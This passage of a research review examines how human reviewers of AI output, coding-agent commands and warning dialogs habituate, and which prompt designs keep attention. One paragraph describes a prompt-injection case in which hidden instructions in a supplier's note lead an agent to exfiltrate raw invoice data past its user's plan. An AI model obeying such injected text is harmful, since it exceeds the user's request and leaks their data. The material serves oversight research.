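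Rarity and stakes probably contribute too. Someone who sees one plan and 40 commands in an afternoon has less chance to habituate to plans, and approving a bad plan can waste the whole afternoon. A typical command matters much less, though an occasional one can do more damage than a bad plan. Anthropic's figures can't show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, researchers could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a single command for others, and vary how many plans and commands people had already seen.

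Some products already reduce the number of prompts by replacing step-by-step approval with a single decision about a plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But an agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The original plan was fine, and the final request also looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

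People who approve commands without reading them may still be supervising the agent in other ways. Anthropic's usage data, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that new users interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share rises with experience. Experienced users may have decided to spend their time watching the work and stopping it rather than answering prompts. The interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch errors, since people also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail.

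### Detection rates for everyday tasks and patient messages

People without a software background did better in a study of an assistant that handles email, travel and payments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 of them approved or denied each of 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Some of the misses may have been deliberate, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

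Yan also provides a limited test of repetition. Another 44 people saw the same seven overreaching actions but only three of the necessary ones, because an automated check had approved the rest. They allowed 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18 actions, so seeing fewer routine prompts brought no visible benefit. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much habituation, and the automated check may have made people more trusting.

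Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error. One draft described a dangerous complication of a child's diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five doctors caught it. Only one doctor corrected all four errors.

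Doctors who edited a draft had not always checked it properly. Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent each erroneous draft unedited, but at least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An organisation that treated edits as evidence of review would have wrongly counted these doctors as having checked the draft properly.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention may have flagged because most drafts were sound, but the study did not measure a decline. Each doctor saw only four errors, too few to show whether they were getting worse at catching them. Overreliance could explain the misses equally well, since 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

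| Study | Items reviewed | Share that were wrong | Detection rate | Change with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding agent's commands | One per session | 13.6% | From about 17% to 5% |
| Biro and colleagues | 18 draft messages | 22% | About 33% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 agent actions | 50% | 45% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 agent actions | 39% | 60% | Not reported |

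Detection was lowest in the study where wrong items were rarest, and higher in the two where about half the items were wrong. Reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and kinds of error, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if rarity does matter, the insurer's reviewer, who sees one bad draft in 50, is more like the testers than like Yan's participants.

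### Clinical notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical record, make errors much more often than the insurer's model. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial products and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of them, depending on how strictly the auditors defined one. These rates are from before clinician review, so they don't show how many errors clinicians catch.

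Studies of clinicians reviewing AI-drafted notes mostly don't measure what share of errors the clinicians catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them for errors. Because the physicians identified the errors themselves, any they overlooked are missing from the count.

*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health that covered 100 hospital admissions and had two levels of review. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. This fits the idea that polished text discourages checking, but it doesn't provide a detection rate or show that residents checked less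 over time.

A controlled trial, *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, counted revisions before and after clinicians received an AI writing tool. The average fell from 1.36 to 1.26 revisions per document among these clinicians, and from 1.27 to 1.23 in a group without the tool. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and even a clear fall might only mean that the drafts had improved.

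Some evidence suggests that human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Misheard words often look wrong on the page, but the review describes omissions as particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice something missing. This may be why results for speech recognition look so much better than those for AI-drafted messages.

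Clinicians in live pilots also edit more than the doctors in Biro's simulation did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians used AI-drafted replies, and that nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, and doctors who choose to use drafts may differ from those who don't. But the simulation showed that frequent editing doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

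### Code review

The longest record of the same people reviewing AI work comes from software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

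The researchers consider habituation the best explanation, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved and they found fewer problems. The researchers didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approvals, but better code still might.

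In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written ones fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. Either habituation to agents' work or improvement in that work could explain the difference. The team also tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that experience predicted approval better. This is weak evidence, because experience and time increase together and the typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews.

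A second analysis of the same data slightly weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, confirmed the rise in approvals but found that reviewers' comments stayed about as long, varied, technically specific and constructive as before, whereas reviewers who had stopped thinking might have written vaguer ones. However, someone who approves code without reading it may leave no comment, and measures of comment quality would miss those approvals. The two papers also share authors, so the second isn't an independent replication.

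Neither paper planted errors or tracked later bugs, so they show that approvals changed but not whether reviewers caught fewer errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two other findings with the same limitation. In one, pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster and received fewer comments than human ones. In the other, an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

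Developers' accounts of their own reviewing suggest a mixture of causes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or they were confident in the AI, which is closer to reasoned neglect than to habituation. Others had reduced their oversight without noticing at the time, as habituation would predict. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, close to the 67% among other developers.

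Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. If developers skipped close review only because they thought the risk was low, those who knew of incidents should have skipped it less often.

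## Do warnings that change their appearance keep attention?

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people check more carefully, so some researchers have tried changing the prompt instead. Their "polymorphic warnings" look different each time they appear.

The idea rests on a theory of habituation from the 1960s, associated with the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov. When a person first sees something, the brain forms a model of it and compares each later sight with that model. If the two match, the brain suppresses its response and the person relies on memory instead of looking. If they don't match, the person pays attention again. On this account, a reviewer who has dismissed the same grey dialog 500 times is mostly responding to her memory of it. If the dialog then turns red or swings into view, it no longer matches that memory, and she looks at it again.

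Vance and colleagues predicted from the theory that attention to changing warnings would fall more slowly, because people don't see any one version often enough to form a firm model of it. They also predicted that attention would recover more overnight, because a weak model fades faster. Their brain scans, eye tracking and phone experiment all showed the slower decline, but none showed the better overnight recovery, so the theory is at best partly confirmed.

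### Shuffled options and the threat of an audit

*Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) describes an early design for email attachments. When someone clicked on a risky attachment, a dialog asked for facts the computer couldn't know, such as whether they were expecting a file from that sender. It then gave advice and refused to open the file if the answers made the risk unjustified. The options appeared in a different order each time, and the final button for opening the file stayed inactive for a few seconds. Shuffling the options targets habit more than habituation, since it stops people from learning where to click.

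*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*, Villamarín Salomón's doctoral thesis (2009), reports a test of these dialogs. Participants played an office worker selecting job applicants or processing insurance claims. Their inbox held ten emails with Word attachments. They needed two of the attachments for the work, and the other eight were suspicious. They did one round with the email program's ordinary dialogs, which gave no warning, and then a similar round with the new ones. The 13 people who did both rounds opened 79% of the suspicious attachments in the first and 52% in the second. In the second round they still opened nearly all the attachments they needed, and they took no longer than in the first.

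The new dialogs always came second, so practice may have helped. Also, only people who had opened at least half of the suspicious attachments in the first round went on to the second, and people selected for a bad result tend to do better next time by chance alone. But this selection can't explain the whole improvement. The 18 people who took the first round opened about 65% of the suspicious attachments on average. Even if the differences between them had been pure luck, the 13 who went on would have fallen back only to about 65%, which would account for roughly half of their drop to 52%.

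The new dialogs helped more later on than when they were newest, which doesn't fit well with the theory that novelty restored people's attention. The gap between the new and ordinary dialogs averaged 36 percentage points after the third suspicious attachment, which implies a gap of only about 12 points on the first three. Villamarín Salomón suggests that people gradually learned how much more effort it took to open a suspicious file and stopped trying. If so, the dialogs worked by making it tedious to open those files. This can't be determined from the experiment, because it tested the shuffling, the delay, the questions and the advice only together.

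Another seven people used an "audited" version, which added a notice that their answers might go to the organisation's auditors. The program locked them out of their email for three minutes the first time they opened a suspicious attachment and for six minutes the second time. After that, they also lost a dollar of their pay each time. They opened 66% of the suspicious attachments with the ordinary dialogs and 27% with the audited ones, and still opened every attachment they needed. The drop was larger than with the version without penalties, but with groups this small, the difference could be chance. The participants disliked the penalties, scoring the audited version 1.9 out of 5 on whether they would recommend it to a friend, compared with 3.1 for the version without penalties. An employer could use this scheme only for errors it already knew about, because the software has to detect a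 wrong approval to penalise it.

### Which changes hold attention best?

Later researchers changed the look of the warning itself. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, used brain scans of 25 people to compare changing warnings with conventional ones. The team had drawn up 12 variations from earlier research on warnings, and four held attention better than the rest:

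- adding a symbol, such as an exclamation mark
- turning the background red
- making the warning jiggle as it appears
- making it zoom towards the viewer

The response to changing warnings weakened less than the response to static ones in brain regions related to attention. The team then showed the four best variations to 80 people on their own computers and used mouse cursor movements as a stand-in for attention. People again habituated less to the changing warnings.

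In the five-day scanner experiment described earlier, half of the warnings changed, each appearing once a day in each of these four variations. Within a day, eye fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of an unchanging warning and about 0.20 with each repeat of a changing one, so attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly. Over all 20 showings that week, it fell only about a fifth more slowly.

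Attention to changing warnings can decline more slowly and still be lower. In the team's model, people began the week with about 0.7 fewer fixations on the changing warnings than on the unchanging ones, and were still about 0.2 behind at the twentieth showing. Vance and colleagues attribute this gap to people being unable to fix their eyes on a warning while it was moving, and adjusted for it by comparing only the rates of decline. That is reasonable for a study of habituation, but each warning was on screen for just three seconds, and an animation uses up some of the time a person could spend reading.

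### Three weeks of changing screens

The phone experiment is the best evidence that a changing appearance affects what people do. For 47 of the students, the permission screen had 16 versions, half of them animated with effects such as flipping, swinging and pulsing. The app store showed each student four versions in rotation and switched to another four every four days. In the final survey, all of these students said they had noticed the changes.

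Adherence ended at 76% among people who saw the changing screens, compared with 55% among those who saw the unchanging one. In the team's model, each changing screen lowered the log-odds of heeding the next by 0.012, compared with 0.027 for the unchanging screen. The table applies both rates of decline from the same starting point.

| Warnings seen | Probability of heeding, unchanging screen | Probability of heeding, changing screen |
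|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 89% |
| 24 | 81% | 86% |
| 47 | 69% | 82% |
| 71 | 54% | 77% |

The model also includes a small initial advantage for the changing screen, which the table leaves out because it could be due to chance. Including it would raise the last figure to 81%, further from the 76% that the team observed. The difference between the slopes is also uncertain. Within its margin of error, the figure after 71 warnings could be anywhere from about 63% to 87%, though even 63% is better than 54%.

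Adherence still fell with the changing screen, and by more than it would have if students had habituated only to a warning's exact look. After 71 warnings, a student had seen each of the 16 versions only four or five times. If habituation to one version had not carried over to the others, and nothing else had lowered adherence, students would still have been refusing about 88% of risky apps. On these figures, about two fifths of the decline seen with the unchanging screen would have happened whatever the screen looked like. Some of that is probably habituation carrying over between versions, since every version was recognisably a list of permissions with a button under it. The other likely causes are boredom and suspicion of false alarms, which a new animation does not address.

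A changing appearance therefore delays the loss of adherence but doesn't prevent it. By the formula, students would become as likely to ignore a risky permission as to heed it after about 174 changing screens, instead of 77 unchanging ones. At fewer than five screens a day, the delay is about four working weeks. The insurer's reviewer, who sees 200 dialogs a day, would reach that point in the late afternoon of her first day instead of at midday. Even if those exact times are wrong, any benefit that wears off after a certain number of showings will be brief for someone who sees hundreds a day.

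The experiment also doesn't prove that variety itself helped. The varied screens were more striking than the plain one, and people habituate more slowly to a strong stimulus than to a weak one. A group that saw the same flipping screen every time would have shown whether variety mattered or any animation would have worked as well. Both groups started at 87%, which suggests that the striking versions had no advantage at first, but the students had just passed a quiz on the risky permissions and had little room to do better.

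### Rotation helped web users but drove many away

The closest long-run test outside security comes from HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Its 27 interventions include a running timer, a hidden news feed, a ten-second wait before the site opens, and a countdown that closes the page. *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) reports three experiments on HabitLab users.

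In the first, 217 new users alternated between periods with one fixed intervention and periods in which HabitLab chose one at random on each visit. The fixed interventions quickly became less effective. Each further day with the same one increased the time people spent on a site by an estimated 25% (margin of error about 4% to 51%). When the interventions rotated, people spent an estimated 96 seconds a day on a site they wanted to avoid, 34% less than the 146 seconds they spent with a fixed intervention.

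But people also gave up on the extension faster when the interventions rotated. After seven days, 68% of those who had started with a fixed intervention were still using the extension, compared with 39% of those who had started with rotation. A second experiment ran for 70 days and compared users by how many interventions HabitLab had switched on for them. At any given time, those with the full set were about twice as likely to leave as those with only one. This result comes from only 91 people, because most users had changed the settings themselves.

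These departures make the 34% figure harder to trust. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that rotation may have driven out people the interventions weren't helping, which would make the remaining users look more responsive than they were. The phone experiment may have a milder version of this problem. If its original 134 students had been split evenly, 12 would have left the unchanging group and 20 the changing one. The split may not have been even, and chance could produce that difference. But if the changing screens led less patient students to leave, the 76% is too high.

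In the third experiment, whenever a new intervention appeared, some HabitLab users saw a message with its name and a reminder that different interventions would appear on different visits. Over seven days, 21% of these users left, compared with 56% of those who saw no message, and the team detected no loss of effectiveness. The changes had apparently confused many people more than they had annoyed them. An organisation that varies its approval prompts should probably tell reviewers in advance that the prompts will change.

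People who use AI agents on their own computers can often turn approval prompts off, as many Claude Code users have done, whereas employees can't uninstall their employer's approval dialog. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021), a later study of HabitLab, let people choose how demanding their interventions were. Harder interventions worked better, with a median Facebook visit of 135 seconds, compared with 185 for easy ones and 199 for none. Yet people drifted towards the easier ones, and over half eventually kept HabitLab installed with no interventions. They also kept asking to be offered the choice again on their next visit, as if they expected to be stricter with themselves soon.

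### Would changing prompts help people review AI work?

None of these experiments involved reviewing AI output, where changing a warning's appearance is likely to help less. In the phone experiment, the risk was written on the changing screen, and a glance was enough to spot it. At the insurer, the errors are in the draft, not the dialog. If the dialog turns red and jiggles, the reviewer may look at it and still not look at the draft. Even if she does go back to the draft, she still has to compare its figures with the claim file to find a wrong one.

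Suppose the phone results carried over completely, so that after three weeks a reviewer read 55% of drafts with an unchanging dialog and 76% with a changing one. If she caught a third of the errors in the drafts she read, about the share that the doctors in Biro's study caught in AI-written messages, the changing dialog would raise her detection rate from roughly 18% to 25%. Some of those doctors may only have skimmed the messages, so a reviewer who read closely might catch more than a third. But even a dialog that made her read every draft could not raise her detection rate above the share of errors she catches when she reads.

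The colours and animations also have a drawback. A red background normally signals danger, but 98% of the insurer's drafts are fine. A reviewer who sees red on a quarter of her approval dialogs, regardless of what the drafts contain, will learn that red doesn't indicate a problem. Because habituation generalises, she may then pay less attention to a red warning that a detector has raised for good reason.

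Changing how a prompt looks is different from changing what it requires people to do. *Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, makes a related distinction between purely visual ways of attracting attention to a security dialog and ones that briefly block a dangerous action. HabitLab's rotation changed much more than appearance, since a hidden news feed and a ten-second wait interfere with browsing in different ways. Its 34% reduction is therefore weak evidence for recolouring a dialog, and somewhat better evidence for varying what people have to do.

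For the insurer, that could mean asking for the sum payable on one draft and the policy clause that supports it on the next, so that the reviewer has to go back to the text instead of answering from memory. Varying the question would also make it harder for her to learn which single line to read in each draft. But she might still read only the line she needs to answer the question and miss an error elsewhere.

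## Do forced waits and forced actions make people look before they confirm?

A doctor with several patients' records open can easily order a scan or drug for the wrong patient. Hospitals have tried to prevent this with prompts much like the insurer's, and researchers there have measured errors instead of clicks or eye movements.

Researchers detect wrong-patient orders with a measure called retract-and-reorder. Software searches the hospital's logs for a clinician who places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers checked the measure by telephoning clinicians soon after these events and asking what had happened. About 76% of the events were real wrong-patient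 errors, according to *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024). In one large health system, there were 11,537 such events among 21.4 million orders in 2018, or about one in 1,900.

The measure counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. It misses wrong orders that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to harm someone. This could make a prompt look better than it is. If doctors who have just confirmed a patient's name feel sure of it and stop double-checking their orders, they would cancel fewer wrong orders, and the result would look like an improvement. But the measure could also understate a prompt's benefit, since about a quarter of the events aren't wrong-patient errors and an identity check wouldn't prevent them.

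### One click or three details

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter, 2013) reports a randomised trial of two prompts in a large hospital system. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes both prompts. One group of clinicians saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. Another group couldn't use the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, sex and age. A third group had no prompt.

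The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and retyping reduced them by 41%. Because these errors are so rare, their number fell by almost the same percentages. If neither prompt affected the quarter of events that weren't real errors, real errors fell by about 21% and 54%.

A doctor can click "confirm" without reading anything, but it is harder to retype a patient's details without noticing a mistake. For example, she might want a scan for Mrs Adams, aged 71, but have opened the record of Mr Brown, aged 45. If she types Mrs Adams's details from memory, they won't match the record and the software will stop her. If she copies the details from the screen, she has to type Mr Brown's initials and age, and will probably realise that she has the wrong patient.

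Retyping also took an extra 6.6 seconds each time, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, so some of the benefit may have come from the pause. The trial could not test this because it had no group that only waited.

The same article describes a similar prompt that a hospital introduced in its emergency department in November 2015. Prescribers could correct one mismatch, in case they had mistyped, but a second mismatch blocked the order. Near-miss wrong-patient orders fell by 35% during the eight-week project. The prompt added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session at first, and an average of 4.0 seconds for people more familiar with the system. They may have been typing faster or looking less carefully. Eight weeks is too short to show whether errors would have risen again.

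### A short wait, two years later

The best evidence on whether the benefit lasts comes from *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015). The researchers added a dialog to the ordering software in five New York City emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, doctors had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, a 30% reduction, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 25% below its original level, according to The Hospitalist.

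The prompt therefore kept about five sixths of its effect, even though doctors must have seen it thousands of times. It took an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, and each dialog lasted at least 2.5 seconds, so doctors saw an average of at most 50 dialogs per shift. A doctor who worked 150 shifts a year could have seen up to 15,000 in two years. The students in the phone experiment lost much more of their initial caution after about 70 unchanging screens.

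This is the most encouraging long-term result for any friction prompt so far, but it may overstate how well the dialog works over time. Residents placed 51% of the orders. Because residents leave, some of those working there two years later had probably started using the dialog only recently and had less time to get used to it. Other changes in the departments could also have raised or lowered the error rate over the two years.

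The dialog may also have kept working because the doctors had so little to check. They already knew which patient they meant to treat, so they could spot a mistake by glancing at the name. The students had to read a list of permissions, and the insurer's reviewer has to compare a whole letter with a claim file.

It isn't clear how much the 2.5-second wait contributed, because Green and colleagues had no group that saw the same dialog without a wait. Their 30% reduction is nearly twice the 16% that Adelman and colleagues found for a single click, which would make sense if waiting helped. But the two studies used different dialogs in different hospitals.

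Displaying patients' photographs may give hospitals a similar benefit without friction, since it takes clinicians no extra time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed a photograph. Rzewnicki and colleagues found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event for children with photographs, about the same reduction as retyping achieved in the randomised trial. However, neither study randomly assigned photographs to patients. Patients who arrive in an emergency may be less likely to have one, and their doctors may be more rushed. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and settings, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

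### What a prevented error costs

In Green's study, each prevented error cost about an hour and a half of physicians' time, even though each dialog took only a few seconds. The reason is that wrong-patient orders are so rare. The cost follows a simple formula:

time per prevented error = time added per item ÷ (base rate × share of errors the prompt prevents)

At a base rate of 2 errors per 1,000 orders and a 30% reduction, the prompt prevented one error per 1,670 orders or so. An hour and a half per prevented error is therefore about 3.2 seconds per order. At 2.1 minutes per shift, a doctor would work about 43 shifts for each error the prompt prevented.

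The insurer's errors are ten times as common as wrong-patient orders were in these departments, but its timer is longer. If the timer added 15 seconds to every draft and raised the detection rate by ten percentage points, each extra error caught would take 15 ÷ (0.02 × 0.10) = 7,500 seconds of waiting, or just over two hours. If it raised detection by only one point, each would take about 21 hours. Whether either is worthwhile depends on what the error would do to the customer. An hour and a half of waiting is easy to justify if it stops a dangerous drug from reaching the wrong patient, but hard to justify if it stops a duplicate blood test that someone would have cancelled anyway.

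### Making people touch the important words

Security researchers have compared waiting, clicking and retyping more directly. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways of drawing attention to the most important line in a dialog:

- highlighting it in yellow on black
- asking people to look at it and click "OK"
- a five-second wait, during which a yellow highlight spread from the approve option to the important line
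- hiding the line and revealing it letter by letter over four seconds
- making people swipe the mouse across it
- making people retype it, with pasting disabled

All of these steps except the yellow-on-black text began only when someone moved the mouse towards the risky option. People could always refuse immediately, so the friction applied only to approval.

The team paid people to review online games without telling them that the study was about security. One game's website displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft software. The publisher's name was "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra i and two zeros, for the others. The 2,277 people who got that far each saw only one dialog. The table gives the results for the plain dialog and the six designs above.

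| Design | Installed genuine software | Installed suspicious software | Installed suspicious software and couldn't identify its publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Extra "OK" click | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Yellow-on-black text | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Five-second wait with moving highlight | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Gradual reveal | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Swipe | 56% | 36% | 26% |
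| Retype | 60% | 32% | 8% |

People who saw the plain dialog installed the suspicious software almost as often as the genuine software. The extra click made little difference, which fits the weak result for one-click confirmation in the hospital trial. The five-second wait roughly halved suspicious installations, with little effect on genuine ones, so people weren't simply giving up because the dialog was slow. (The swipe's advantage over the plain dialog could be due to chance, but it was clearer when the team combined the swipe with the moving highlight.)

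Retyping was the best at making people read the publisher's name, but about as many people installed the suspicious software as with the wait. Of the 31 people who typed out the fake name and installed anyway, 23 could later pick it from a list, so they had evidently read it. The other eight couldn't identify the name, even though they had typed it a few minutes before. In early tests, people who read the name and installed anyway often explained that they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

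A forced action can therefore fail even when people complete it properly. They may copy the words without taking them in, or take them in without seeing why they matter.

### Longer waits and false rejections

A second experiment used a dialog requesting access to the computer's storage, either for a harmless website cookie or for every file on the machine. The team compared a five-second wait with a ten-second one, both with the moving highlight.

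With the longer wait, the share of people who granted the dangerous request fell from 27% to 19%, but the share who granted the harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. Each group had only about 35 people, so these figures are imprecise, but there is no sign in them that the extra five seconds helped people tell the two requests apart. Some people probably just lost patience with the dialog. Retyping had a similar drawback in this experiment. Only 23% of people who had to retype granted the harmless request, compared with 57% of those who saw the plain dialog.

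An organisation that looked only at the detection rate would count the longer wait as a success. Employees can't abandon a work task as easily as someone trying out a free game can, so a longer timer at the insurer would probably not cause many false rejections. Reviewers would be more likely to switch to another window until the button turned blue.

### After 20 or 200 repetitions

So far each person had seen the dialog only once. To test repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues gave people the deliberately dull job of dismissing as many pop-up dialogs as possible by clicking "yes". A status line in each dialog showed how many they had dismissed. After a while, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish the study early. The researchers recorded whether people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

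In the 2013 version, about 14% of people with the plain dialog did so after two and a half minutes of clicking, compared with 58% of those who had to swipe and 73% of those who had to retype the line. But everyone had seen the dialog several times by then, so the experiment couldn't show whether these designs slowed habituation or had worked better from the start.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) therefore varied the number of repetitions. People got the new instruction after one, three or 20 ordinary dialogs, or after 150 seconds of dialogs. The table uses the counts for 2,567 people in Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014). The percentages are the share who pressed "no" at the first opportunity.

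| Design | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | After 150 seconds | Typical number of dialogs in 150 seconds | Median time on the 20th dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% | 192 | 1.2 seconds |
| Yellow-on-black text | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% | 198 | 1.0 |
| Wait with moving highlight | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% | 50 | 6.8 |
| Gradual reveal | 77% | 79% | 55% | 56% | 48 | 7.0 |
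| Swipe | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% | 77 | 3.9 |
| Retype | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% | 24 | 12.9 |

The coloured text did fairly well when people saw it once, but after 20 showings it was no better than the plain dialog. How people respond to a new design may therefore not show how well it will work after repeated use.

Waiting improved attention from the start but did not slow its decline. Between the first dialog and the twentieth, the odds of noticing the instruction fell by a factor of about 3.3 both with the plain dialog and with the wait and moving highlight. People with the wait were still far more likely to notice the instruction after 20 dialogs because they had started with much higher odds.

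Swiping and retyping showed no decline, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe both as resilient to habituation. But after 20 dialogs, people who had to swipe noticed the instruction slightly less often than those who had to wait. Swiping did better only in the 150-second test, and the gradual reveal did about as well there. Swiping's main advantage was speed, since with practice people could swipe in under four seconds.

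The 150-second comparison also favours the slower designs, because people with the plain dialog got through about 192 dialogs in that time, while people who had to retype the line got through 24. Comparing the designs at 20 dialogs is fairer, and retyping did clearly better there.

Retyping may have worked so well partly because people hated it. Pressing "no" ended the study early with full pay, which was a stronger incentive for people copying out sentences than for people clicking once a second. The researchers suggest this may be why people who had to retype the line became more likely to notice the instruction as the task went on. A reviewer who finds a prompt tedious gets no such reward for reading carefully, and her quickest way past it is usually to approve the draft.

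Even with retyping, 13% of people missed the instruction after 20 dialogs. They could press "yes" only after copying out the status line, so they must have typed the instruction to press "no" and then pressed "yes". A few may have wanted to continue, as one participant in the 2013 version did because they found the task fun.

On the twentieth dialog, people took 2.7 seconds longer with swiping than with the plain dialog, 5.6 seconds longer with the wait and 11.7 seconds longer with retyping. At 200 drafts a day, these steps would take the insurer's reviewer an extra 9, 19 or 39 minutes. Her present 15-second timer could take up to 50 minutes, and there is less evidence for it than for any of the three. Both designs that made people wait gave them a reason to look at the important line, because something moved on or towards it. Her timer turns a grey button blue, which draws attention only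 to the button. Neither these experiments nor the hospital studies isolated the effect of such a timer.

### Does swiping really resist habituation?

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of the experiment with the original software, using only the plain dialog and the swipe. The swipe again worked better than the plain dialog, but this time its effect declined with repetition. Among people who had to swipe, 55% noticed the new instruction after one dialog and 37% after 20. With the plain dialog, the share fell from 28% to 15%. The odds of noticing roughly halved in both cases. With about 90 people in each swipe group, a drop of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

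The team then ran a larger experiment with 1,236 people. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned a bonus of 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted one signed "Unknown". Others had no bonus. The researchers offered everyone the full bonus afterwards.

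The possibility of losing money reduced the share of wrong choices by about 12 percentage points with the smaller bonus and 14 with the larger one. Among people who got the plain dialog, starting with 20 routine messages instead of one increased the share of wrong choices by about 16 points. Swiping removed nearly all of this increase, so it did seem to keep working here despite repetition.

These results are hard to reconcile with the replication. The larger experiment also varied repetition and rarity together. People who started with 20 routine messages later saw an unknown one about once in 20 messages, while people who started with one routine message saw an unknown one about half the time. Swiping may have helped people notice rare problems without slowing habituation. For now, there is good evidence that swiping works better than a plain dialog, but mixed evidence that it resists habituation.

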